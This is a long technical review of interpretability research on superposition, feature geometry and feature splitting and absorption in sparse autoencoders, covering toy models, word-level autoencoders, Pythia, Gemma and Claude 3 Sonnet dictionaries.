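The closest parallel in the 2022 paper is the run with two sets of three correlated features in three hidden dimensions. When a set is on, its features take independent values between 0 and 1. A short calculation, not from the paper, shows that their sum, scaled to unit length, then has an average square ten times that of any similarly scaled difference between them. A linear network would therefore learn the two sums first, one per set, and have one dimension left for the four remaining differences.

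The toy network of Elhage and colleagues also began with a PCA-like solution of this kind before it reached the octahedron described in the previous section. The loss fell in distinct stages, each matching a simple geometric rearrangement of the feature directions. Partway through, the features in some runs went straight into an antiprism (two parallel triangles, one twisted relative to the other), while in others they formed opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues thought the earlier analysis would probably extend to their model, but noted that it concerns how representations branch, not their final angles.

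Sudden changes also occur without any hierarchy. In another run, Elhage and colleagues tracked the dimensionality of many independent, equally important features that all ended up in opposite pairs. Some features' dimensionality jumped between fixed values, and features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. They called these "energy level" jumps and suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps. Because the features were statistically identical, the order in which they jumped can't reflect structure in the data.

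Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied such jumps in a network small enough for exact formulas. It has six features and two hidden dimensions, and exactly one feature is active at a time. They proved that regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero and training can stall. The square has directions for four of the six features and a loss of about 0.11. The pentagon has directions for five and a loss of about 0.069, and the hexagon has directions for all six and a loss of about 0.048.

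In their training runs, the loss plateaued at the values of such critical points and dropped abruptly between them. In some runs, the network went from a square to a pentagon and then learned to output the missing feature's average value. Each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. In simple cases, this coefficient is half the number of independent weight changes that affect the loss. The coefficient is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon.

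Chen and colleagues also calculated which arrangement is most probable under Bayesian inference, given n training examples. Bayesian inference balances fit against complexity, and the most probable arrangement changed from the pentagon to the hexagon at between 600 and 700 examples. Ordinary training never made that switch in their experiments, even with 1,000 examples. The number of features a network represents can therefore depend on the arrangement in which training got stuck, as well as on the data and the width.

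In these runs, a missing feature acquires a direction, so nothing divides. Like the linear network, the runs show a pattern of plateaus and drops, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of this pattern for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

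The strict order may not hold under superposition either. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) compares two kinds of network learning 1,024 features of steeply declining importance. The network without superposition learned only about the first 400, in order of importance, while the one with superposition learned all 1,024 in parallel. This seriously limits the linear theory, which also does not cover cases where there are more features than dimensions, because a linear network never benefits from storing the extra features.

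### Language models

The coarse-to-fine order appears in small models trained on text. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied the same analysis to a table of which words can follow which contexts. They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". The model had learned the broad classes of animals and plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and it learned narrower classes, such as things that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200.

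Their theory uses a simplified loss and assumes at least as many dimensions as words in the vocabulary, so superposition is unnecessary. They found that single modes often had no clear meaning. Recognisable categories, such as past-tense verbs or proper names, appeared only when they combined the signs of five to seven modes.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) reports a corresponding result for width. It studies word2vec, which learns word vectors from how often words appear near each other. A word2vec model with d dimensions approximately keeps the d strongest modes of a normalised co-occurrence table. Words that are closer in WordNet, a database of "is-a" relations, co-occur more often, and in a small taxonomy of organisms each further step cut the fitted co-occurrence measure to about 29% of its previous value. From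 this decay alone, Nava and Wyart proved that the strongest modes separate broad branches first, which means that adding dimensions adds finer distinctions.

They found the same pattern in the output word vectors of Gemma 2B, a Google language model, and concluded that the pattern needs no mechanism specific to hierarchies. So a direction that separates animals from plants is weak evidence that a model has a distinct "animal" feature, because pairwise word statistics would produce it anyway.

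The order in which the network learns its modes is less robust, because it also depends on the training algorithm. The 1/s rule holds for ordinary gradient descent, but *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports that spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the Muon optimiser, learns all the modes of a deep linear network simultaneously.

In larger language models, some changes go from specific to general instead. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed concepts across training checkpoints using crosscoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that learn one shared set of latents for several checkpoints. More universal concepts gradually replaced those tied to particular tokens or languages.

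A concept also doesn't have to be learned in a single jump. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, examined 12 linguistic concepts at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For each concept, they measured how sensitive the loss was to the directions representing it. This sensitivity generally first peaked at or before the point when the concept's readability was increasing fastest, but for some concepts it stayed high or rose again later in training.

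## Word clusters that loosen as a network widens

In the 2022 toy model, features that tend to occur together move to right angles when there is room. In networks trained on text, related words often keep similar directions, and some groups are arranged in a sensible order, such as the days of the week, which lie in sequence around a circle. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the superposition hypothesis does not fully explain this, because if directions overlap only for lack of space, the particular overlaps should mean little. A reader who reviewed the post objected that a full table of correlations between features would already contain most of this structure.

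Prieto and colleagues tested an idea similar to that objection. They kept the network of Elhage and colleagues but replaced its invented features with words, whose correlations come from real text.

### Words as features

In the Bag-of-Words Superposition setting, the text comes from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles divided into records (lines or paragraphs). The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and very common words such as "the". Each sample covers 20 consecutive records and is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones, with a 1 for every word that appears anywhere in them. Each entry in the list is a feature, so we know the true features exactly. Two features are correlated if their words tend to appear in the same stretch of text.

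There are 1,621,198 training samples and 180,133 validation samples. Their total is 19 less than the 1,801,350 lines listed for the dataset's training portion on Hugging Face, which hosts it. Sliding a 20-line window along one line at a time would produce this number of samples, so neighbouring samples apparently share 19 of their 20 records. If the authors picked the validation samples at random, nearly all of them have a near-duplicate in the training data, and the validation scores are a weak test of performance on new text. A replication on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, used separate chunks of ten records and also produced clusters of related words and a circle of weekdays.

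The network is again the tied ReLU autoencoder, now with one column of W for each word. It was trained at many hidden widths m and compared with a linear version without the ReLU.

### Interference that helps

A word's reading again splits into signal and interference. In the linear version, if we measure every value relative to its average, the bias drops out:

x′ᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Iᵢ, where Iᵢ = Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ

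with the sum running over every other word j. Writing εᵢ for the error xᵢ − x′ᵢ and rearranging gives

Iᵢ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)xᵢ − εᵢ

If the error is zero, the interference is purely constructive. It equals the part of the signal that the word's own direction does not supply, so it is zero when xᵢ is zero and grows in proportion to xᵢ.

The best linear network performs PCA, so it loses whatever varies outside the top m principal components. Its error is zero exactly when the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of features varies together, has rank m or less. In that case, all the variation lies within m directions, however many features there are.

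An idealised calendar, which is not from the paper, shows how much interference can contribute to reconstructing a feature. Suppose the twelve months have places θₖ evenly spaced around a circle and that, at a time of year θ, month k has the value cos(θ − θₖ). All twelve values follow from cos θ and sin θ, so the data have rank 2 and a linear network can reconstruct them perfectly using two dimensions. It represents the months as directions 30° apart, each with a squared length of 1/6. When θ is exactly at January, January's own signal contributes 1/6 of its reconstructed value and the other eleven months contribute the remaining 5/6.

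A linear network gains nothing from overlapping directions when features are independent, but here it stores twelve features in two dimensions without merging any of them. Prieto and colleagues therefore describe PCA as a form of superposition.

The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so some error remains. Part of this error appears as small positive readings for absent words. A network can use correlated words for part of the signal while also removing these false readings with a negative bias and a ReLU.

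Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks the weights by in effect penalising the sum of their squares, favours the constructive solution. If a network relies on filtering, each word's own signal has to arrive at nearly full strength, so its direction needs a length of about 1, and the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of words represented. Elhage and colleagues note that the lengths in the 2022 pentagons are slightly above 1, to make up for what the negative bias subtracts. For a projection onto m dimensions, the squared lengths add up to exactly m. With 10,000 words and m = 800, the average squared length is 0.08 per word.

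### Twelve features on a circle

The first experiment used twelve synthetic features, representing the months, with a cyclic pattern of correlations. Each sample starts from a random point on a circle, and months closer to that point are more likely to appear. Under the default settings in the paper's appendix, a month at the chosen point appears with a probability of about 0.95, and a month a quarter of the way round the circle from it appears with a probability of 0.12. A typical sample contains about four months, so these features are far from sparse.

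The linear network projected all twelve features onto the circle at every width that forced it to compress them. The ReLU network changed its arrangement with width:

| Hidden width m | Arrangement in the ReLU network |
|---|---|
| Below 6 | Circular structure, as in the linear network |
| 6 to 10 | Opposed pairs |
| Close to 12 | A separate axis for each feature |

The change at six dimensions makes sense because that is just enough to fit twelve features in opposed pairs. With the default settings, months on opposite sides of the circle appear together in only about 0.5% of samples, so opposed directions rarely cause errors. Once the pairs fit, the ReLU can recover nearly everything, and the circle disappears even though the correlations haven't changed.

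Prieto and colleagues distinguish the two regimes by the kind of decoder needed to recover the features. Features with overlapping directions are in linear superposition if a linear decoder can still recover them to a chosen accuracy, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. The circle is an example of the linear kind and the opposed pairs of the non-linear kind. Synthetic features arranged on a figure of eight or a sphere gave similar results. The linear and ReLU networks had similar overlaps at two or three dimensions and different ones at larger widths.

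### Ten thousand words

With real text and m = 200, words formed distinct clusters by meaning or type, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. By m = 800 the clusters had weakened, but training the network with weight decay restored them.

The evidence for this pattern is visual. The directions were plotted with UMAP, which places points on a plane so that near neighbours stay near each other, and the 4,000 most frequent words were coloured by category. Two other drawing methods also showed clusters. UMAP preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the plots don't measure how far a cluster has loosened. Weight decay also varied widely between experiments, with a coefficient of 4 in the extended comparison of widths but 0.05 in a small transformer trained as a further check. We can't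 infer from the clusters alone how strongly the pressure from weight decay acts in an ordinary language model.

The paper measures overlap within two groups of words, the twelve months and the first ten Roman numerals, as the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps between the directions in each group. The result is zero when all the directions in a group are at right angles. In narrow networks, both groups had an ordered structure. As the width grew, the months approached right angles first, while the Roman numerals kept their structure. Months are more frequent, so giving them separate axes reduces the loss more. (According to one caption in the paper's appendix, the months keep their structure longer, which contradicts the main result.) A single network can therefore loosen one family of words and not another, just as the toy network with three correlated pairs could merge some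 pairs and not others.

A word can also sit in the right cluster before the network can reconstruct it. Words still clustered by meaning when their reconstruction had an R² below 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is equivalent to always guessing the word's average. The network projects a rare word onto directions that it shares with related words, which can show that the word is medical, for example, but not which medical word it is. Similarly, the narrow linear networks in the previous section separated animals from plants before they could distinguish a canary from a salmon. Finding "poodle" next to "terrier" is therefore weak evidence that a network can distinguish the two words.

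A linear decoder, trained to check that the months were in linear superposition, recovered them with an R² of 0.98, although no two months were at right angles. However, a word with an axis almost to itself would also pass this test, because the definition requires some overlap but sets no minimum. With an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words in a network with m = 800 were in linear superposition and 4,073 were in non-linear superposition. But 800 dimensions have room for 522 separate axes, so the count doesn't show how many of these words depend on constructive interference.

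### "Beatles" and "Christmas"

As a better test, the authors compared how well the network reconstructed a word when it was the only one in the sample and when it appeared in real text. If interference only did harm, the network would reconstruct the word best when it appeared alone.

"Beatles" and the surnames of the band members had an R² near zero on their own but above 0.5 in real samples. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples containing "Beatles". The word's own signal is too weak to overcome the negative bias, but related words raise the total above zero. When the related words appear without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppress most of the false signal for "Beatles".

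"Christmas" is more frequent and gets a longer direction, but its reading in isolation is only 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "day" add much of the rest, and context again helps in 81% of the samples. The "Christmas" direction lies near "December" on the circle of months, so months on the opposite side lower its reading. If all twelve months appear, their effects nearly cancel, and the network doesn't falsely detect "Christmas". For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, context from words such as "barometric" helped in every validation sample.

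A drawback of this arrangement is that "Christmas" gets a weaker reading in an unusual context than it does alongside "December". The reading along a word's direction therefore depends partly on the other words around it, even though the feature records only whether that word is present.

### Shapes without co-occurrence

Correlated inputs can't explain every circle, because networks trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) also arrange numbers in circles, even when no two numbers occur together more often than others. To account for such cases, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features from value-coding ones. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a word is "cat". A value-coding feature is a quantity that a linear readout can recover, such as a latitude or the sine of an angle.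 Doubling a presence-coding feature only strengthens the signal for "cat", but doubling a cosine changes the value it represents, sometimes to a number outside the range a cosine can take.

Value coding appeared in two networks. One took two of the 1,000 most populous US cities and predicted which of eight compass directions led from one to the other. Each pair appeared only once across the training and validation data, so there was no pattern of co-occurrence to copy. Subtracting coordinates would solve the task, and the network did learn coordinates. A linear probe fitted on some cities predicted the locations of others with an R² of 0.98. The other network added numbers modulo 113, and its value-coding features were sines and cosines.

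The authors then tested whether the networks used these directions, by replacing either everything else or the directions themselves with uninformative values:

| Directions kept | Accuracy on city directions | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.9% | 100% |
| Value-coding directions only | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| All except value-coding directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions in each case but had most of the effect. When we plot the cities along two such directions, they form a map. The underlying features are two coordinates, so a thousand overlapping city features aren't needed.

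Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether a shape matches the pattern of co-occurrence. If it does, superposition can explain it, and if the inputs are uncorrelated, value coding is the better explanation. The test works well in these examples because only one explanation is available. In a language model, months co-occur in a cycle and are also useful for calculating dates, so both explanations could apply to the same circle. Prieto and colleagues leave separating the two in realistic networks to future work.

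Data can have structure even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Nearby cities lie in similar directions from most other places, so the network has to produce similar outputs for them. Saxe and colleagues' linear network likewise had to produce similar outputs for the canary and the salmon.

### Attraction and repulsion

The order of preferences that Elhage and colleagues found still holds, in that correlated words move towards right angles as the network widens. But with the graded correlations of real text, placing related words close together can be an efficient way to reconstruct many distinct words, because each keeps its own place among its neighbours. The older account treated this closeness as a second-best arrangement on the way to collapse. Weight decay also favours keeping related words close at widths where the network would otherwise separate them.

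The outcome depends on the training objective and the rest of the feature distribution as well as on correlation, as Shi and colleagues also stress. These influences are hard to separate in one of the paper's own experiments. Longer chunks of text made the reconstructions more nearly linear and reduced the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance, which fits the theory. But they also increased the number of words active per sample, and in the 2022 toy model, more frequent activity was enough to push correlated pairs towards PCA.

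Prieto and colleagues acknowledge that they have no complete theory of when constructive interference outweighs filtering, and that a bag of words is much simpler than what a language model represents. Their small transformer produced clusters and a circle of months, but its task was to list the words it had seen so far, which is still a form of reconstruction.

They also want to extend the work to networks without tied weights. In a tied network, the same direction writes a word into the hidden layer and reads it out, so any overlap between two words affects both readings. With separate weights, the network can write two words along similar directions and read each along a direction that avoids the other.

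Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide some evidence on this. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) multiplied the overlap between two latents' decoder directions by the average product of their activations, so that an overlap counts only if both latents are active together. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. When the encoder and decoder shared directions of length 1 and had no bias, the directions of latents that were often active together moved towards right angles. Adding a bias or letting the encoder's weights vary in length allowed such latents to overlap positively, and untying the encoder from the decoder produced the largest constructive contribution. They see a parallel with the effect of weight decay on the word networks.

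In the untied SAEs, the positive and negative interactions together amounted to about 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length, and their net contribution was positive, at about 15–25%. Constructive overlap therefore doesn't require tied weights, at least among latents. But the measure is positive whenever two active latents have decoder directions less than 90° apart, even if the overlap makes the reconstruction worse. For "Beatles", the comparison with the isolated word showed that the overlap reduced the error.

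## Feature splitting in dictionaries of a one-layer language model

The term "feature splitting" comes from Bricken and colleagues, who found that the latents of their sparse autoencoders formed groups of similar latents, and that these groups grew as the dictionary did. Unlike in the toy experiments, the network stays fixed and only the dictionary changes.

The network is a one-layer transformer. Its attention block passes information between positions in the text and feeds a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with 512 ReLU neurons. The network was trained on 100 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. Each SAE was then trained on about 8 billion recordings of the MLP's activations.

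Only a nearly linear step lies between these neurons and the network's output, which is a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Each latent therefore has two descriptions: the tokens on which it fires and the next tokens whose scores it raises. The SAE isn't trained on the network's predictions, so a latent's effect on them helps to check that it matters to the network and doesn't only reflect a pattern in the text.

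Larger dictionaries preserved more of the network's behaviour. When the MLP's activations were replaced with a reconstruction from 4,096 latents, the network kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP provides. With 131,072, it kept 94.5%. Better reconstruction alone doesn't show that the extra latents match real features.

### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 encodes arbitrary data, such as an image attached to an email, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-latent dictionary has one latent for base64, which seems to fire on every token of such strings. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together cover roughly the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

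Of the three latents found for one context, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. Having three latents for the same context had at first looked like a fault. The letter and digit latents support nearly the same next tokens, but the digit latent supports digits much less. This is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into a single token, so the token after one containing a single digit is not a digit.

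The third latent followed no obvious rule, but its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces, gave a clue. The examples that activated it most strongly contained stretches that decode into readable ASCII text, while those for the other two latents did not. The researchers were not looking for this distinction, which makes it more convincing than a latent that confirms what they expected.

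The three latents have similar decoder columns, but the encoder, which is untied from the decoder, reads them along directions that are further apart.

A latent can also fire where a related one fails to. In five randomly chosen examples, the main latent for Arabic script fails to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different Arabic latent fires in exactly those places. This resembles the feature absorption that *A is for Absorption* later studied.

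### "The" in mathematical prose

A second family consists of latents for technical writing. The smallest dictionary has a latent that fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, and the larger ones divide this territory by subject. The latents also differ in the words they support next:

| Latent | Dictionary size | Next words it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "The" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
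| "The" in machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

To trace such families, Bricken and colleagues compared the activations of latents from different dictionaries. For each pair, they computed the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations, first on the tokens where one fires and then on the tokens where the other fires, and kept the higher value. Taking the higher value lets a narrow latent match a broad one, because the broad one is usually active wherever the narrow one is. They linked the pair if the value was above about 0.4.

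A latent in a larger dictionary can have several parents in a smaller one, so the links do not form a tree, and latents merge as well as split. For example, a small dictionary might have some latents for a word in any context and others for a context with any word. A latent for "the" in physics in a larger dictionary would then have parents of both kinds. In the branching data that Saxe and colleagues used, by contrast, every category had exactly one parent. However, the threshold of 0.4 for drawing links was chosen partly to keep the graph small enough to read, and a stricter threshold would remove some of them.

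### The letter P

Small dictionaries also contain many latents that fire strongly on a single token, apparently every time it occurs. One fires on "P" at the start of a word that the tokenizer splits, such as "Pattern" into "P" and "attern". These latents are puzzling because the network could learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without using its MLP.

Bricken and colleagues explain these latents as features that have not yet split. On this account, the network has many features for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the prediction, and a small dictionary represents them with a single latent. Larger dictionaries do contain many latents for "P" in different contexts.

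The evidence is weaker here than for base64. The finer P latents were found by looking for them, not with the similarity measure. An SAE trained on a copy of the network with randomly shuffled weights also had many single-token latents, although a shuffled network has no learned features to blend. A single-token latent is therefore only weak evidence of a hidden family. The same control supports the richer latents, since the shuffled network's other latents were hard to interpret.

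### Tight clusters of "true features"

When the authors plotted the decoder columns of three dictionaries together using UMAP, latents from the larger dictionaries fell in the same clusters as related, coarser latents from the smaller ones. They conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features". On this view, the network arranges these features in tight clusters, and a dictionary that is too small returns broader latents that cover roughly the same features.

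If they are right, dictionary size matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary is still an accurate summary of the network. A researcher could use coarse latents to identify the kinds of behaviour in a large model, then finer ones to study a particular kind.

The conjecture has to explain why related features are so close together, since the features in the 2022 toy model were mostly spread apart. Bricken and colleagues suggest that related features may be active together or may have similar effects on the output, and they suspect the second reason is more important. For example, several features might fire on full stops in different kinds of text. All of them should make a space and a capital letter more likely, so they need similar patterns of neuron activity. The toy model did not include such shared effects.

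The base64 latents are a good test of the two explanations. Their decoder columns are close, even though the latents for letters and for digits should rarely fire together and features that never occur together in the toy model tend to point in opposite directions. We'd expect this closeness if shared effects on the output matter. The canary and the salmon in Saxe and colleagues' network were close for a similar reason.

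The paper's closing discussion is more cautious about the idealised set and says that finding the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed problem. Some features might be continuous, with no definite number of parts to find. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) model how such features affect dictionaries as they grow in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Alternatively, a true number may exist but not need to be matched exactly, because a dictionary of the wrong size still shows the features at some coarser resolution. The paper also reports an unsuccessful attempt to choose between dictionaries using an information-based measure.

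### Is "the" in physics one feature or two?

One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Separate latents make sense for a word like "die", which is an article in German and means something quite different in English. It is less clear why a network would represent "the" separately in physics and mathematics.

Alternatively, the network may have one feature for "the" and another for physics, and activate both. Researchers call this a compositional code, while a code with a separate feature for each pairing is a local code. *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, gives the two hypotheses. Either the network uses a compositional code and the SAE turns it into a local one, or the network itself uses a local code, at least in part, and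 the SAE recovers it correctly.

A local code is sparser, so the L1 penalty may push the SAE's dictionary towards pairings that the network doesn't have. If so, better training methods might recover "the" and physics as separate latents from the same network.

The argument that the network really uses a local code rests on how it makes predictions. Separate features have additive effects on the logits. If "the" and physics have separate features, a physics context shifts the odds of "Lagrangian" against "dataset" by the same factor after "the" as after "of" or "very". A dedicated feature for "the" in physics can set the score of each next word for that combination, which allows sharper predictions. Bricken and colleagues believe that the network uses a local code to some extent.

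I expect sharper predictions to help any network trained to predict text, but the latents in the table above don't establish that this network has that advantage.

Adding a general "the" feature to a machine-learning feature would also make "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. Stronger evidence would be a latent whose predictions differ from those given by the sum of its supposed component features.

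### Merging without superposition

A network can also merge features for reasons other than crowding. Before turning to SAEs, Bricken and colleagues tried to train networks without superposition, in the extreme case by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. Individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

Suppose each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, and that feature determines the next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. Its loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct token.

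- If the neuron fires only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty. On the other three quarters of inputs it has to choose among three equally likely tokens, so the loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, two tokens are always equally likely. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The neuron that responds to two features does better, even though nothing is in superposition. With no neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or about 1.39.

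This extends the example with figures that are not from the paper. When every feature predicts a different token, a neuron's benefit depends only on how often it fires, and is largest when it fires on half of all inputs. If A alone made up half of all inputs, a neuron that fired only for A would be as good as any other. With four equally common features, firing for A and C works as well as firing for A and B, so the merged features needn't be related. But if A and B predict the same token, firing for both gives a loss of ½ ln 2, or about 0.35, while firing for A and C still gives 0.69. Shared effects on the output therefore favour merging related features as well as placing them close together.

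No dictionary, whatever its size, could undo this merging, because the neuron has the same activation for A and B. The argument also depends on the loss. The two arrangements can do equally well under squared error, which SAEs are trained on, so the example doesn't explain why a dictionary would merge features.

### San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether any of this would carry over to a model of practical size. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic had released that March. They found splitting there too:

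| Latents in the dictionary | Share that never fired | "San Francisco" latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

The middle column comes from a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but so many were dead that it had only about 12 times as many working latents.

Latents with related meanings again had decoder columns that lay close together. The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still.

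Some latents in the larger dictionaries had no parent. In this neighbourhood, both had a group of latents about earthquakes, and the smallest dictionary had nothing similar. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* connects such differences to the two parts of an SAE's training loss. A latent for something new mainly improves the reconstruction, whereas a finer version of an existing latent makes the description sparser.

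Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often it appeared in text. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one in N tokens, where N is the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, this was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

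A missing latent is weak evidence that the model doesn't know a concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. That dictionary had eleven latents for San Francisco, so it subdivided a common subject before it had covered rarer ones. Combinations of other latents may still represent the missing concepts. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

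### Two readings of splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the finest latents are the real features and that small dictionaries blur them together. In the LessWrong post *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, Demian Till argues instead that the network has a smaller set of more general features, and that the SAE produces the finer latents by combining them. Till reasons that the sparsity penalty rewards a dictionary for giving a common combination of features its own latent.

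Both readings predict the clusters. If the finest latents are real, they are close together because they have similar effects. If they are combinations, the latents for "the" in algebra and "the" in physics are close because both contain the direction for "the". Split latents' different effects on the model's predictions also fit both readings, since a combination has the combined effects of its parts.

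Comparing networks provides only slightly stronger evidence. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random initialization and fitted a matching dictionary of 4,096 latents. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its closest counterpart in the other network was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The latents are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. But the same method produced both dictionaries, so if it systematically combines features, it would combine them similarly in both networks.

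A commenter on Till's post pointed out a problem with the idea of an unlimited dictionary. With unlimited latents and data, an SAE could give every input its own latent. Reconstruction and sparsity would both be perfect, but the dictionary would contain no information about how inputs resemble one another. Till doubted that a standard SAE could fully reach this point, because a latent tuned to one input would also fire on strong inputs in nearby directions. Even so, it is risky to define the true features as those an unlimited dictionary would return, because splitting might continue well past them.

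The two readings imply opposite choices of dictionary size. If the finest latents represent real features, researchers should keep enlarging the dictionary until the splitting stops. If Till is right, a larger dictionary may fill up with variations on common combinations of features, making the general features harder to find, while some rare features still have no latent.

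## Parent and child features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers can test these two readings by creating synthetic data with a general feature and a more specific one, then checking whether an SAE finds both.

### A gap in the parent latent

*A is for Absorption* reports the simplest test of this kind. The data have four features with orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space, so there is no superposition. One feature is on in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%, and a feature that is on always has strength 1. The SAE has an L1 penalty and four latents, as many as there are features.

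When the four features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them exactly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features a child of the common one, so that it was on only when its parent was, and kept its overall frequency at 5%. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features, but the parent latent now fired only when the child feature was absent, and the child latent's decoder column became the sum of the parent and child directions.

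Let the parent feature's direction be p and the child's be c. The parent latent's encoder direction is p − c. An input containing only the parent is p, so the parent latent's activation is 1. An input containing both features is p + c, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the parent latent stays off. The child latent fires instead, and its decoder column restores both p and c. The autoencoder reconstructs both inputs perfectly, so the reconstruction error doesn't reveal that the parent latent is off when the child is present.

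The SAE learns this solution because it is sparser. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. If every decoder column has length 1, the expected L1 costs are:

- **Faithful solution:** the parent latent fires at strength 1 on 25% of inputs and the child latent on 5%, which costs 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30.
- **Absorbed solution:** the parent latent fires on only 20% of inputs. On the other 5%, the child latent has to produce p + c, which has length √2, so the cost is 0.20 + 0.05√2 ≈ 0.271.

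The paper's proof does not limit the length of the columns, and without a limit the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Fixing the length gives a fairer comparison, since an SAE with columns of unlimited length could reduce its L1 penalty just by lengthening them and shrinking its activations.

Training can also reach the absorbed solution gradually. If the child's column includes a fraction δ of the parent's direction, the penalty on an input with both features is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to √2 at δ = 1, so every step towards absorption lowers the loss.

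Absorption doesn't depend on the L1 penalty. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents per input, also absorbed the parent when trained on 12 features including one parent and one child. The data had about 2.14 active features per input and the SAE was allowed an average of two active latents, so using one latent for both parent and child left room for another feature.

When the parent's strength varies, absorption is only partial, because a single latent can't adjust the two features separately. The researchers give these examples:

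| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent supplies about 0.78 of the parent's direction each time, and the parent latent supplies any remainder. The hierarchy doesn't have to be strict. Even when the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time, the parent latent dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 in the child's presence.

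### The word "short"

To look for such gaps in a language model, the researchers needed a property whose true value they knew for every input, so they chose the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word, such as "dog", whose first letter the model had to supply. They mostly used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and SAEs trained on it from the public Gemma Scope collection, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

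For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation vector, for each letter. Most letters had one or two latents whose directions clearly matched the probe's, but no SAE's latents detected first letters as well as the probes did. When L0 was low, the latents were usually correct when they fired but missed many words. A high L0 reduced the misses but produced more false positives.

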